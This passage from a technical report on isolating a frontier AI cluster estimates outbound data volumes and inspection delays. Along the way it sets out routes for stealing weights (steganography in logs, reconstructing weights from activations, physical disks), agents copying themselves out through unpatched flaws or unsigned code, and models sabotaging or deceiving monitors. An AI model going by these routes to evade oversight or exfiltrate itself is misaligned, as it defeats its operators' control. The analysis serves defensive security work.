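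Another approach is to analyze the logs inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing systems that handle large volumes of data there so that their traffic never reaches the boundary. An AI model in the enclave could read the logs and send out a page of conclusions. The logs would still need filtering first, because the average log in *L4* is about 4 billion tokens, which would cost about $21,000 to read at RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens. Engineers would also need some of the original lines to check the model's conclusions, particularly if they suspected the model of sabotage.

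In an exceptional case, the operator could copy a log onto an encrypted disk and take it to a guarded room in the SL5 Network. But a disk large enough to hold a 1.8 TB log could also hold the weights, so someone would have to verify the disk's contents before it left, which could take longer than the searches the copy was meant to replace.

After each costly failure, engineers will want to export whatever record would have helped them diagnose it. Diagnosis took an average of 34.7 hours in the study by Jiang and colleagues, on a platform without these restrictions. If the whole example cluster stood idle for that long, the lost time would cost about $7 million at the assumed $200,000 an hour. The actual loss should usually be smaller, because a run can often resume on other machines before anyone has found the cause. Even so, exports will keep growing after such incidents unless the operator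 also removes records that nobody reads.

### Crash dumps

Crash dumps need stricter treatment than other records because they can contain pieces of the weights. If each accelerator has 192 GB of memory, the eight in one server have 1.5 TB in total, enough to hold the example cluster's whole model. If the cluster runs the finished model with a full copy on one server, a full dump from that server could give a thief all the weights. During training, the weights are usually spread across more servers, so each dump would hold a smaller part.

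The server's ordinary memory can also contain weights, for instance while the software is saving a checkpoint, so a dump that leaves out the accelerators' memory may still contain them.

The SL5 Standard offers some protection here by requiring accelerators to block the host computer from reading sensitive memory and to encrypt data again before the host can access it. The host's dumps should then contain no readable weights from the accelerators, but they are also less useful for debugging because engineers cannot see the values that caused the crash. Current hardware does not fully meet the requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected part of the host's processor, and commercial designs do not try to defend against physical attacks.

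The safest approach is to keep the dump inside and send out a short crash report. A program could fill in a fixed form with the error code, the software versions and the names of the functions that were running. At 10 KB each, reports for 53 failures a day would total about half a megabyte. Including only permitted fields is safer than deleting the secret parts of a dump, because a deletion program has to find every place where weights might appear.

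After a hardware fault, the manufacturer's engineers may ask for a dump. They normally work outside the SL5 Network, so the file would have to cross both boundaries. The operator can often avoid sending that file by running the same program with random numbers in place of the weights. If the fault occurs again, the new dump contains nothing worth stealing. If it occurs only with the real weights, the operator may have to bring the manufacturer's engineer to the machine under escort.

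### How small the outbound records could be

The assumptions above give the following daily traffic out of the Weight Enclave, or across the single boundary in the simpler design.

| Record sent out | Volume per day |
|---|---|
| 500 training metrics from the largest run, at 16 bytes a reading | 69 MB |
| The same metrics from 100 other runs, in the compact format | 1.7 GB |
| Telemetry summaries and alerts | 13 MB |
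| Full telemetry from 10 accelerators | 1.4 GB |
| Log excerpts for 53 failures | 530 MB |
| One 30-second performance trace | 280 MB |
| Crash reports | 0.5 MB |
| Total | 4.0 GB |

Nearly 80 per cent of the total comes from the 100 other runs and the telemetry sample. An operator could cut the total to about 1.3 GB by recording the smaller runs once a minute and sampling one accelerator instead of 10. Searches after a difficult failure would add tens of megabytes on the days they happen.

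Some researchers who study weight theft also expect these flows to be manageable. They worry mainly about thieves hiding data in a model's answers, which a public AI service has to send out in large quantities. They think an operator can cap other channels, such as logs, at small transfer sizes. One of them has acknowledged, though, that it is unclear how large the minimum necessary logs would be compared with the answers. A reader of their work pointed out that insiders have long used logs to smuggle out data and that ordinary industry practice is poor at stopping them.

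The same researchers recommend making logs less variable as well as smaller. A free-text line of 100 bytes can hold up to 800 bits of hidden data. A program's choice from a list of 1,024 fixed messages carries only 10 bits, although numbers in the messages and their timing add to this. Fixed messages are less helpful when something unexpected happens, because the list may have no entry for it.

An AI laboratory could measure the minimum on an ordinary cluster before isolating it. For several months, its monitoring software could count how often people open each metric, log line and trace, and engineers could note which ones they needed to solve each failure. This would miss rare failures that did not happen in those months, but it would replace the table's most uncertain assumptions with data.

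## Outbound evaluation results, sample outputs and the work of AI agents

Researchers find out what a model can do by giving it tasks and studying the results. These may be scores, a sample of the model's answers, or transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did. An evaluation's transcripts can take up thousands of times as much space as its scores, so the outbound volume depends mostly on which of these results people need outside the cluster.

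As with metrics and logs, these results count towards the outbound cap in both designs.

### Scores, sample answers and transcripts

A score can be as small as one bit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each run is one agent's attempt at one task and either succeeds or fails, so all the outcomes would fit in less than 4 KB. Each score also needs a label with the model, task and settings, so 100 bytes per run is more realistic.

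The same project has published its transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The logs total 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 tokens per run, or 460 KB at four bytes per token.

This average may overstate the length of a transcript that stores each message only once, because agents usually resend the whole conversation to the model at every step and the 2.5 billion tokens may include those repeats. But a research task that takes an agent hours would probably produce a longer transcript than most of these tests.

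Sample answers are much smaller than transcripts. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a study of text compression, reports the average length of answers from Opus, the largest of the three Claude models it used. The averages ranged from 164 tokens for short programming tasks to 1,083 tokens for competition mathematics, or about 0.7 to 4.3 KB.

Suppose researchers on the example cluster carry out 100,000 evaluation runs a day.

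| What leaves | Size of each | Number a day | Volume a day | Time to send 1 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100 bytes | 100,000 | 10 MB | 270 years |
| Sample answers | 4 KB | 10,000 | 40 MB | 68 years |
| Transcripts of one run in 100 | 460 KB | 1,000 | 460 MB | 6 years |
| All transcripts | 460 KB | 100,000 | 46 GB | 22 days |

The cluster's 1,000 researchers could not read all those transcripts. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in eight hours, or about 640 KB. Together the researchers could read 640 MB a day if they did nothing else, and the transcripts come to about 70 times that. Only software can go through the full set, and the operator can run it inside the boundary.

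Image and video samples are larger. A thousand images of 200 kilobytes each come to 200 MB. A thousand ten-second clips at 5 megabits per second come to 6.3 GB, more than the previous section's total for metrics, logs and traces. Researchers who work on video would have to watch fewer clips, accept lower quality or get a higher cap.

### What a score leaves out

Exporting only scores would eliminate almost all of this traffic, but it would lead researchers to some wrong conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. On one benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answers online. After paying for runs of an airline customer-service test, they discovered from the transcripts that the test's software had included real test examples in the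 agent's instructions, which made the results worthless.

They found these problems using Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for behaviour that a researcher describes, and then checked some of the flagged transcripts by hand. In their main analysis, they searched 1,634 transcripts for six things, including broken instructions, failed tool calls and shortcuts.

An operator could run a similar search inside the enclave. Six 100-byte labels for each of 100,000 runs add 60 MB a day. If the search flags one run in ten and sends out 2 KB of text around the relevant passage from each, the excerpts add another 20 MB. A researcher who finds an excerpt puzzling can request the whole transcript, and 500 such requests would come to 230 MB.

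A search of this kind finds only what someone thought to describe. Researchers may notice other things by reading full transcripts of randomly chosen runs, which is a good reason to keep sending out one in 100. The searching model may also be unreliable, particularly if it is a copy of the model under test and the test concerns deception. For deception evaluations, it would be better to search with a different model and have people read a larger sample.

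### How much research agents write

Evaluations are a small part of the traffic if the laboratory also uses AI agents as researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on this work. In a September 2026 Reuters report on that post, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni writes that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. The example cluster has the same number of agents.

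If each agent writes 50 tokens a second without a break, the daily total is:

30,000 agents × 50 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 518 GB

This is about half the size of the example weights. Sending it requires only 6 megabytes per second, which an office internet connection could carry, but a thief with access to that link could send out the weights in under two days.

The speed of 50 tokens a second is an assumption, and agents stop writing while they wait for programs to finish. Much of what they write may also be reasoning that only the model uses. The table shows how much the total depends on these factors.

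| Assumption for 30,000 agents | Volume a day | Time to send 1 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second, no breaks | 1,037 GB | 23 hours |
| 50 tokens a second, no breaks | 518 GB | 1.9 days |
| 20 tokens a second, no breaks | 207 GB | 4.8 days |
| 50 tokens a second, a quarter of the time | 130 GB | 7.7 days |
| The same, with four-fifths of the text kept inside as reasoning | 26 GB | 39 days |

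A rough check is possible because Soni reports that Anthropic screened more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds. At a constant 50 tokens a second, an agent would write 4,000 tokens per decision. That is possible for a model that reasons at length, but it seems high for an agent that mostly runs short commands and waits for them to finish. At 500 tokens per decision, the agents would write about 65 GB a day. The true volume probably lies between the table's second and last rows.

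A check based on transcripts is less useful. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the share flagged at one or two in every 1,000, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At 460 KB each, that would be 3.3 to 6.6 TB a day, many times more than the agents could have written at 50 tokens a second. A billion decisions a month spread over that many transcripts is only two to five decisions in each, so Anthropic's transcripts are probably much shorter than complete benchmark runs.

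All these figures describe a company whose agents work without a cap. The number of agents may also grow quickly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. It also calculates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. With ten times as many agents, every volume in the table would be ten times as large.

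### Where the agents' experiments run

A research agent needs a model to decide what to do next and a computer to do it, by running code, editing files or starting a small training job. The SL5 Standard's *Security Architecture Overview* places the model inside the Weight Enclave and these experiments outside it, so every command and line of code has to leave the enclave before it can run. The experiment's output travels inwards, so it doesn't count towards the outbound cap.

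If an agent's test programs also run outside the cluster during an evaluation, the commands it sends and the replies it receives are already outside. Researchers can use them to assemble a transcript that lacks only the model's reasoning.

Moving the experiments into the enclave would remove most of the agents' outbound traffic, but it would put newly written code beside the weights. That code may contain an ordinary mistake, malicious code the agent copied from an imported package, or even the agent's own attempt to get a copy of itself out. The signed-code rule is meant to keep such programs away from the weights, but the operator could not apply it to agents' work, because one decision per agent every 80 seconds would mean testing and signing more than 30 million actions a day.

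A tight cap on outbound data is not enough to make unsigned code in the enclave tolerable. At 1 GB a day, sending the weights out over the network would take 1,000 days, even if the attacker controlled every machine in the enclave. But the cap does not stop a program from altering the model, interfering with the software that approves other programs, or writing the weights to a disk that somebody later carries out. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to limit the damage when other defences fail, and an operator who allows unsigned code has given up one of those defences in advance.

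This is an accepted risk of the single-boundary design. The agents' code never crosses the boundary, so their 518 GB a day does not count against the cap, and the experiments run in the same zone as the weights.

As a compromise, the operator could give the experiments their own computers in the same building, with a fast link from the enclave and a tight outbound cap around both zones together. Unsigned code would run on machines that don't hold the weights, and the agents could send it unlimited text. If an attacker used the fast link to copy the weights into the experiment zone, the weights would still be behind the tight cap. However, the zone with the most unpredictable software would also be the best placed to receive stolen weights. The operator would also have to put many accelerators there, and experiment results could reach people only through the outer cap.

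### Sending out less of the agents' work

*Prevent Exfiltration*, the part of the SL5 Standard that requires the cap, suggests several ways to shrink the model's output before it leaves the enclave. The simplest is to remove thinking tokens, the reasoning that many models write out before answering or running a command. The model has to read this text again later, but it can do so inside the enclave. In the table above, keeping four-fifths of the text inside reduces 130 GB a day to 26 GB.

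The proportion of generated tokens that leaves the cluster is an assumption, and it varies with the task. A model working on a proof may reason for thousands of tokens and then output one line, while a model writing a long program sends out most of what it generates.

The loss matters most to safety researchers, who want to read the reasoning because it can reveal that a model is cheating or plans to deceive someone. The operator can store the reasoning inside the enclave and have monitoring software read it there, so little of it may need to leave. Mint reports that about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week at Anthropic go to human reviewers. Fifty full transcripts of 460 KB each total 23 MB. A laboratory that wanted more human review could send out 100 times as many, or about 330 MB a day.

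When many agents work on related problems, combining their results reduces the volume of data sent out. If 100 agents test variants of a training method, one of them can collect the findings and send out a single table. This shortens reports to people, but it doesn't reduce the code that each agent must send to its own experiment. To reduce that, an agent can send only the lines it has changed, because the outside computer already has the rest of the file.

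The last suggestion is to have the protected model write a general plan and let weaker models in the SL5 Network carry it out. If each of the 30,000 agents sent out one 2,000-token plan (8 KB) every hour, the total would be 5.8 GB a day, and a thief would need 174 days to move 1 TB at that rate. The weaker models would write the code, run it, fix the errors and send back a summary. They would run outside the enclave, so the text they generate would not add to its outbound traffic.

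How well this works depends on the gap in ability between the models. If the weaker model is almost as good, the laboratory loses little, although a model that good may itself need protection. If it is much worse, it will misinterpret plans or fail to get experiments running, and the stronger model will have to send corrections. Twenty corrections of 500 tokens each would add 40 KB, five times the size of the plan. The approach probably suits routine experiments, where the stronger model can specify every step in advance, better than new kinds of work, where each step depends on the result of the last.

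The operator can also run some agents entirely on weaker models outside the enclave. If those models can complete half the tasks, the agents' outbound text falls by half without any of these techniques.

### Compressing the text

Any remaining text can be compressed. The idea of combining compression with an upload limit goes back to a post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that text compresses much more than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a language model can compress text.

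Their lossless method, arithmetic coding, relies on the fact that a language model predicts text. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the token that actually comes next takes up roughly this many bits:

bits for a token = −log₂(probability the model gave it)

A token the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in 1,000 takes about ten. Without a model, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs about 17 bits. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same predictions and so recovers the exact text.

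A language model compresses text into a smaller file when it predicts the text better. Rinberg and colleagues sorted LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, into 50 groups by topic. For each of ten groups, they trained an adapter, a small addition to a model that makes it better at predicting one kind of text. They used Mistral-7B, which is small by current standards. On conversations not used in training the adapters, the model alone reduced the text to 0.18 of its original size. With the adapter for the matching topic it reached 0.09, and with adapters for other topics it averaged 0.13.

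In practice, the adapter has to be chosen, and a search program that used only the user's prompt chose correctly about 55 per cent of the time, which was enough for a ratio of 0.10. On WildChat, a second collection of conversations, the right adapters improved the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10.

These ratios are relative to text already stored as token numbers, at about two bytes per token. The example cluster's volumes assume four bytes per token, so a ratio of 0.09 reduces them to about 1/22 of their original size. The table applies the published ratios to the largest of the agents' likely totals.

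| Form of the agents' text | Published ratio | Volume a day | Time to send 1 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | – | 518 GB | 1.9 days |
| Token numbers, two bytes each | 1 | 259 GB | 3.9 days |
| gzip, a common compression program | 0.77 | 200 GB | 5 days |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 47 GB | 21 days |
| Mistral-7B with the right adapter | 0.09 | 23 GB | 43 days |
| Shorter rewrite, then compressed | 0.034–0.039 | 9–10 GB | 99–113 days |

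Compression also works on text after its reasoning has been removed. If the 26 GB a day from the earlier table compressed as well as the chatbot conversations did, it would shrink to about 1.2 GB a day and take more than two years to reach 1 TB. Agents' commands and code may compress differently. For the code and technical conversations in the test, the compression ratio was 0.28 with the model alone, the worst of the ten topics, but 0.10 with the right adapter. Adapters trained on a laboratory's own code might do even better.

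Model-based compression works only if the sender and receiver calculate exactly the same probabilities. AI hardware often produces tiny differences between runs, and one mismatch can make the rest of a message unreadable. The enclave could catch some of these failures by decoding each message before sending it, but not those that occur because the machines outside behave differently. The receiver also needs enough computing power to run the compression model on every token that arrives, which is 1.5 million tokens a second in the plain 518 GB case.

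Compressed text also looks like random data, so anyone inspecting it must decompress it first. The cap still limits how much an attacker can send, provided it applies to the compressed size.

#### Rewriting and yes-or-no questions

The lossy method in the table's last row has the model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. Rinberg and colleagues tried it on 90 competition mathematics problems. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but the compressed files shrank by only about half, because the rewrites had fewer stock phrases and so each character was harder to predict. The compression ratio was 0.039 with a single rewrite and 0.034 with the most compressible of ten. Accuracy changed by no more than a few percentage points.

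This is suitable for explanations and reports but not for code, because a program may not run after small changes. It also spoils an evaluation in which the researcher wants to know exactly what the model wrote.

Their most extreme method uses only ten bits. A small model attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model answers them, and the small model revises its work. Only the ten answers have to leave the large model's computer, because that computer can run a copy of the small model to reproduce the questions. Ten bits is 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of the large model's full answer.

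The method often fails. On easier benchmarks, it corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that the small model got wrong and a larger one got right, though the highest figure comes from only 12 problems. On harder benchmarks, it corrected 7 to 38 per cent. Much of the improvement came from giving the small model a second chance. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 19 per cent when it answered its own questions and 23 per cent when the large model answered them. On the competition problems, it did better without the large model's help.

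The large model was also given the correct solution when it answered the questions. In research nobody has the solution yet, so the results there could easily be worse. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post that accompanies the paper, says the scheme is not ready for production because it compresses only some responses. Setting a cap today on the assumption that agents can communicate this way would be premature.

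### A rough count from about 20 safety researchers

The same post gives a rare estimate of how much AI output researchers use. A group of about 20 people who work on AI safety, using models through programming interfaces and coding agents, together receive about 5 GB a week from the site where the models run and send in roughly 20 times as much. The larger inbound volume is plausible because agents repeatedly send the model the whole conversation, along with the files they have read.

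Outbound traffic is 250 MB per person a week, or about 36 MB a day. If the example cluster's 1,000 researchers each generated that much, the total would be 36 GB a day, or 1 TB in four weeks. Inbound traffic would be about 5 TB a week, which a 1 Gb/s link could carry in half a day.

The estimate falls within the range for the 30,000 agents, between 26 and 518 GB a day, but it is weak evidence. The post calls it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not explain how the researchers got their figures. The byte count may or may not include the formatting around each message, which can be considerable when a service sends an answer a few tokens at a time. The 20 researchers are the author's peers, who may use agents much less or much more than staff at a frontier laboratory. They also had no cap, so they had no reason to avoid waste.

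The outbound traffic of AI research appears to be mainly text that machines read. Each of these researchers receives 36 MB a day, more than 50 times what a person could read in eight hours. A cap based on how much people read would stop most of this work, unless the agents' programs run on the same side of the boundary as the model.

A public AI service faces a harder version of this problem because it has to keep sending answers to its customers. The traffic that such providers must allow is often hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). A research cluster doesn't have to serve the public, so it can block traffic that a public service must allow.

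### Interpretability data

Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its answers. They record activations, the numbers each layer calculates as the model processes a token, and look for patterns that correspond to concepts or intentions. These recordings can be far larger than the model's weights.

Suppose the example model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers per token at two bytes each:

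100 layers × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes = 3.3 MB per token

The same token takes up four bytes as text. A full recording reaches 1 TB, the size of the weights, after about 305,000 tokens, or fewer than three average runs from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

| Recording | Volume |
|---|---|
| One layer, one agent run of 115,000 tokens | 3.8 GB |
| All layers, the same run | 377 GB |
| One layer, 1 billion tokens | 33 TB |
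| All layers, 1 billion tokens | 3.3 PB |

Most of these files are too large to send out under any data cap that protects the weights. Interpretability also needs direct access to the weights, for instance when a researcher changes an activation and runs the rest of the model to see the effect. The SL5 Standard therefore keeps this research inside the Weight Enclave.

Activations can also reveal the weights. Much of a layer's work is multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. If a recording contains both the inputs and outputs of that multiplication, they form a set of linear equations in which the weights are the unknowns. For a matrix with 16,384 inputs, recordings from about 16,384 sufficiently varied tokens are enough to solve the equations, apart from rounding errors. This would be an inefficient way to steal a model, because the recordings are larger than the matrix, but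 an inspector still cannot approve a file of activations simply because it contains no weights.

The findings are usually small. For a researcher studying 1,000 patterns, 20 passages of text that trigger each one, at 400 bytes per passage, total 8 MB. A chart is less than 100 KB. But some findings are too large to send. A dictionary that describes a million patterns in one layer, with 16,384 numbers for each, is 33 GB, so it would have to stay in the enclave next to the recordings.

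A signed program like the one for searching logs could let researchers choose a text, a layer and a pattern from their desks and receive a few kilobytes in return. This would work well for questions the program's developers foresaw, but interpretability researchers often need to calculate something nobody has calculated before. A method that works on an open-weight model outside may find nothing in the protected one because the two models represent the same concept differently, and the researcher would need another signed version of the program to find out why.

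## How long each flow can wait, and how long inspection takes

How long a flow can wait depends on what sits idle or unprotected in the meantime, and has little to do with file size. An interpretability researcher who waits a day for a signed program loses a day of work, while a stopped training run on the example cluster costs $200,000 an hour.

The table ranks the example cluster's main flows by how long each can wait. These delays are estimates, and several rest on judgement about which work would stop. The last column gives the most thorough inspection that fits within each delay.

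| Flow | Direction | One transfer | Tolerable delay | Inspection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | In | 200 bytes | Seconds | Check of a digital signature |
| Security alarm | Out | 100 bytes | Seconds | Automatic check against a fixed form |
| An agent's next command or piece of code | Out | 2 KB | Seconds | Automatic only |
| Alert about a fault that needs a person | Out | 100 bytes | A minute | Automatic check against a fixed form |
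| Training metrics | Out | 2 KB | A few minutes | Automatic check of the format |
| Fix for a stopped run | In | 20 KB | An hour | Automatic tests and reviewers on call |
| Evaluation scores and sample answers | Out | 50 MB a day | A few hours | Automatic, with spot checks |
| Human ratings | In | 10 MB | A few hours | Automatic |
| Security patch | In | Up to a few GB | 2 to 7 days | A day or more of testing and review |
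| Results for a published paper | Out of the SL5 Network | 10 MB | Weeks | People read everything |
| Text corpus | In | 120 TB | Weeks | Automatic, with samples for people |
| Video | In | 2.25 PB | Months | Automatic, with samples for people |

The video is about 10 trillion times the size of the shutdown order and can wait hundreds of thousands of times as long. Large deliveries can therefore go through slow inspection, while the most urgent messages are small enough for a simple device to check immediately.

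Two flows are both urgent and large. Remote screens need a reply within a fraction of a second and could send out 9 TB a day, but the operator can avoid them by giving researchers text terminals or offices inside the boundary. Agents' commands and code are harder to avoid. If an agent makes one decision every 80 seconds, an inspection that adds ten seconds makes each decision take about an eighth longer, and one that adds ten minutes makes it take 8.5 times as long.

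### Faults that stop a training run

Large training runs stop too often for people to handle every stop. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. Automated recovery still kept the run training more than 90 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues cite 466 interruptions for the same run, which probably includes planned stops.

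More recent papers let us check how this rate changes with cluster size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with much larger clusters. The last column of the table scales each rate in proportion to the number of accelerators, with eight per server.

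| Cluster | Reported rate | Rate for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 504 accelerators | 17 failures in 55 days | 61 a day, one every 23 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 accelerators | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 47 a day, one every 30 minutes |
| Meta, about 32,000 accelerators | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | 29 a day, one every 50 minutes |
| Meta's own estimate for 100,000 | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 a day |

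The two Meta rates do not match, although both come from the same paper. Even so, the whole range is less than a factor of three wide, and the 53 failures a day assumed earlier for log excerpts falls inside it. An estimate in *MCCL* (2026) for the links between accelerators and network switches gives a similar answer. If each link lasts five years on average and each accelerator has one link, then:

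5 years ÷ 100,000 links = 26 minutes between failures

The usual way to recover from a fault is to stop every accelerator, replace the faulty server and restart them all from the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues found that this takes up to ten minutes with about 100,000 accelerators. If a run fails every 18 minutes, a ten-minute recovery leaves eight minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time. Their own method restarts only the group of accelerators that contains the fault while the other groups continue, which raises the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

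If every restart also had to wait ten minutes for outside approval, conventional recovery would take 20 minutes, and the next failure would usually happen before recovery finished. The software that restarts a run therefore has to work without any message crossing the boundary.

The same is true of the software that finds the faulty server. Meta's tool collects traces from all the accelerators every 5 to 20 seconds and completes each analysis in under five seconds. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time and otherwise gave a short list that included it. The traces take up as much as 1 MB per accelerator, or 100 GB on the example cluster, but the result is just the name of one server or a short list.

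### Faults that need a person

Diagnosing silent data corruption, in which hardware returns wrong results without reporting an error, is harder to automate. On Meta's job with about 32,000 accelerators, Salpekar and colleagues classified 37 of 678 interruptions as this or another numerical fault. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and tested it.

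*LLM-PRISM* (2026) gives lower rates. It reports six interruptions from silent corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training. Scaled to the example cluster, the Llama 3 figure is about two interruptions every three days. Meta's 5.5 per cent of interruptions would be 1.6 to 4.4 a day, though one bad server can cause several of them.

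If four faults a day need a person, and the whole cluster stands idle until each alert arrives, a ten-minute inspection of each alert would cost about $133,000 a day. This is an upper estimate, because a run can often continue without the suspect server. The delay is a small part of an investigation that lasts a day, but it recurs with every question the engineers ask. For a fault like the one with the 32 weights, they would also need a signed program that can examine individual weights inside the enclave and report which server to test.

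Other faults slow a run without stopping it. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. If an alert spends an hour in inspection, many of these slowdowns will be nearly over before anyone learns of them.

A failure may also trigger no alert. *Mycroft* (2025) describes cases in which training halts with no obvious warning and the accelerators sit idle until someone notices. The cluster should therefore send a short message at regular intervals to confirm that training is advancing, so that people can treat a missing message as an alarm.

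A channel for all of this can be extremely slow. One 100-byte message every ten seconds comes to 864 KB a day. Each message can be a fixed form with the time, the training step, a fault code and a server number, and a simple device can reject any form with a value outside the permitted range. A thief who controlled every byte would need more than 3,000 years to send out 1 TB. The channel could still leak an algorithmic secret in a day, which is a greater concern when the alerts go to an ordinary company network than to a desk in the SL5 Network.

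The alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. The air gap blocks pager messages to engineers at home, so without an exception the operator has to keep engineers in the building day and night. Even with a pager, an engineer's journey to the office would take far longer than any automatic inspection. The night shift would probably be cheap for the example cluster, since one hour of idle accelerators costs as much as a year's pay for many engineers.

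### Security patches

A patch corrects a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. RAND's 2024 benchmarks set deadlines for installing patches, and the deadlines get shorter at higher security levels:

| Level | Personal work devices | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | Up to a month in difficult cases |
| SL2 | 7 days | 21 days |
| SL3, critical patches | 2 days | 7 days |

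RAND says a machine that misses the SL2 or SL3 deadline should lose access. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it, so the SL3 deadlines, which also cover firmware, apply at SL5 too.

SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of changes to the code through which people and programs use the weights, so that several people have time to notice a malicious change. A patch to that code on a production system must therefore arrive after one day and before seven days.

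An isolated cluster can meet the seven-day deadline if the work starts promptly. Suppose staff outside take four hours to notice and download a patch, and screening takes another four. Engineers test the patch on a few machines for two days, reviewers take the required 24 hours, and installation across the cluster takes another day. The total is 104 hours, a little over four days, of which the transfer takes seconds or minutes. Anaconda's monthly deliveries to air-gapped customers would often miss both the seven-day and the 21-day deadlines.

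The work would be frequent. RAND found 186 flaws from 2022 that a public database listed as exploited in real attacks, or about one every two days. The database listed 47 of them as highly valuable to attackers. Many of the 186 would not have affected the software on a research cluster, and the rate may well have changed since.

#### Whether isolation makes patches less urgent

On an ordinary network, anyone on the internet can try a newly published flaw against a server within minutes. Nobody outside the SL5 Network can send traffic to a machine inside it, so a distant attacker acting alone can't exploit a flaw in its login software. An operator might reasonably conclude that monthly patches are enough and that longer testing is worth the delay, because a bad patch could stop the cluster.

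Past infections of air-gapped systems show that relying on this too heavily is risky. RAND lists several cases in which malicious software reached isolated or sensitive machines on USB devices, including infections at US nuclear power plants, the Agent.btz infection of the US Department of Defense in 2008, and Stuxnet, which a mechanic allegedly carried into an Iranian nuclear site. Once inside, such software has to exploit something, and an old, unpatched flaw is the easiest choice. An insider can exploit the same flaws directly.

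Incoming files are another route for attackers. The example cluster takes in text, images, packages and user conversations every day, and programs inside have to open all of them. An image file built to exploit a flaw in an image library works as well across a diode as over the internet, although the attacker cannot see whether it worked. The machines in the staging area are the most exposed because they open every file before anyone knows whether it is safe.

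The cluster's own agents could also exploit old flaws, for example to copy themselves out of the cluster. Daily deliveries of news and code may contain a public description of a flaw, and an agent could read it days before the patch has been tested.

Fast patching is also risky, because an attacker may have tampered with the patch. RAND cites the SolarWinds attack, which spread through a supplier to large technology companies and US government departments. A waiting period gives other users time to discover tampering, but it may have to be long. Seven days would have been too short in 2018, when malicious code in a popular JavaScript package went unnoticed for nearly two months and people downloaded the package 8 million times.

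It seems sensible to patch the staging machines first, within a day or two, because they handle hostile files directly. Desktops and servers that handle imported data should come next, within RAND's deadlines. Machines deep in the enclave that run only signed programs and read only screened data can probably wait the full week for a thorough test.

The warning about a flaw is more urgent than the patch. A 10 KB advisory can enter within an hour, and staff can often turn off the vulnerable feature or hold back the type of file that triggers the flaw until the patch arrives.

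### Alarms and shutdown orders

Security alarms have the shortest deadlines in the published rules. The standards for US intelligence facilities that Thiergart and colleagues adopt require guards to respond to an intrusion alarm within 5 minutes where secret material lies open, and within 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. The 5-minute limit probably applies to a running server with weights in its memory. If guards need four of those minutes to reach the room, the alarm has one minute to reach them, and delaying it for inspection would be too risky.

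The outbound cap affects how urgent the alarm is when the theft is over a network, but not when a thief carries out a disk. On a link capped at 1 gigabyte a day, or about 12 kilobytes per second, a thief can send out 3.5 MB in five minutes. On the 2.5 Gb/s link for remote screens, the thief can send out 94 GB in the same time, almost a tenth of the example weights. A tight cap therefore gives the guards and security staff days to investigate instead of minutes.

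An intruder who controls the cluster may also try to delete the evidence. RAND's SL4 benchmark protects monitoring logs by sending them over one-way links to a separate isolated network, so that nobody can edit them back through the link. The logs can stay on that network, and only the alarm has to reach a person.

Staff outside the cluster would send a shutdown order inwards if they learned that an attacker was inside or that a model was behaving dangerously. The order could be a fixed command with the time and a digital signature, about 200 bytes in all. It cannot wait in the staging area behind a 120 TB corpus, so it needs its own one-way link to a device that accepts only a few commands, such as pause, suspend an account, or cut the power. The device checks the signature in well under a second.

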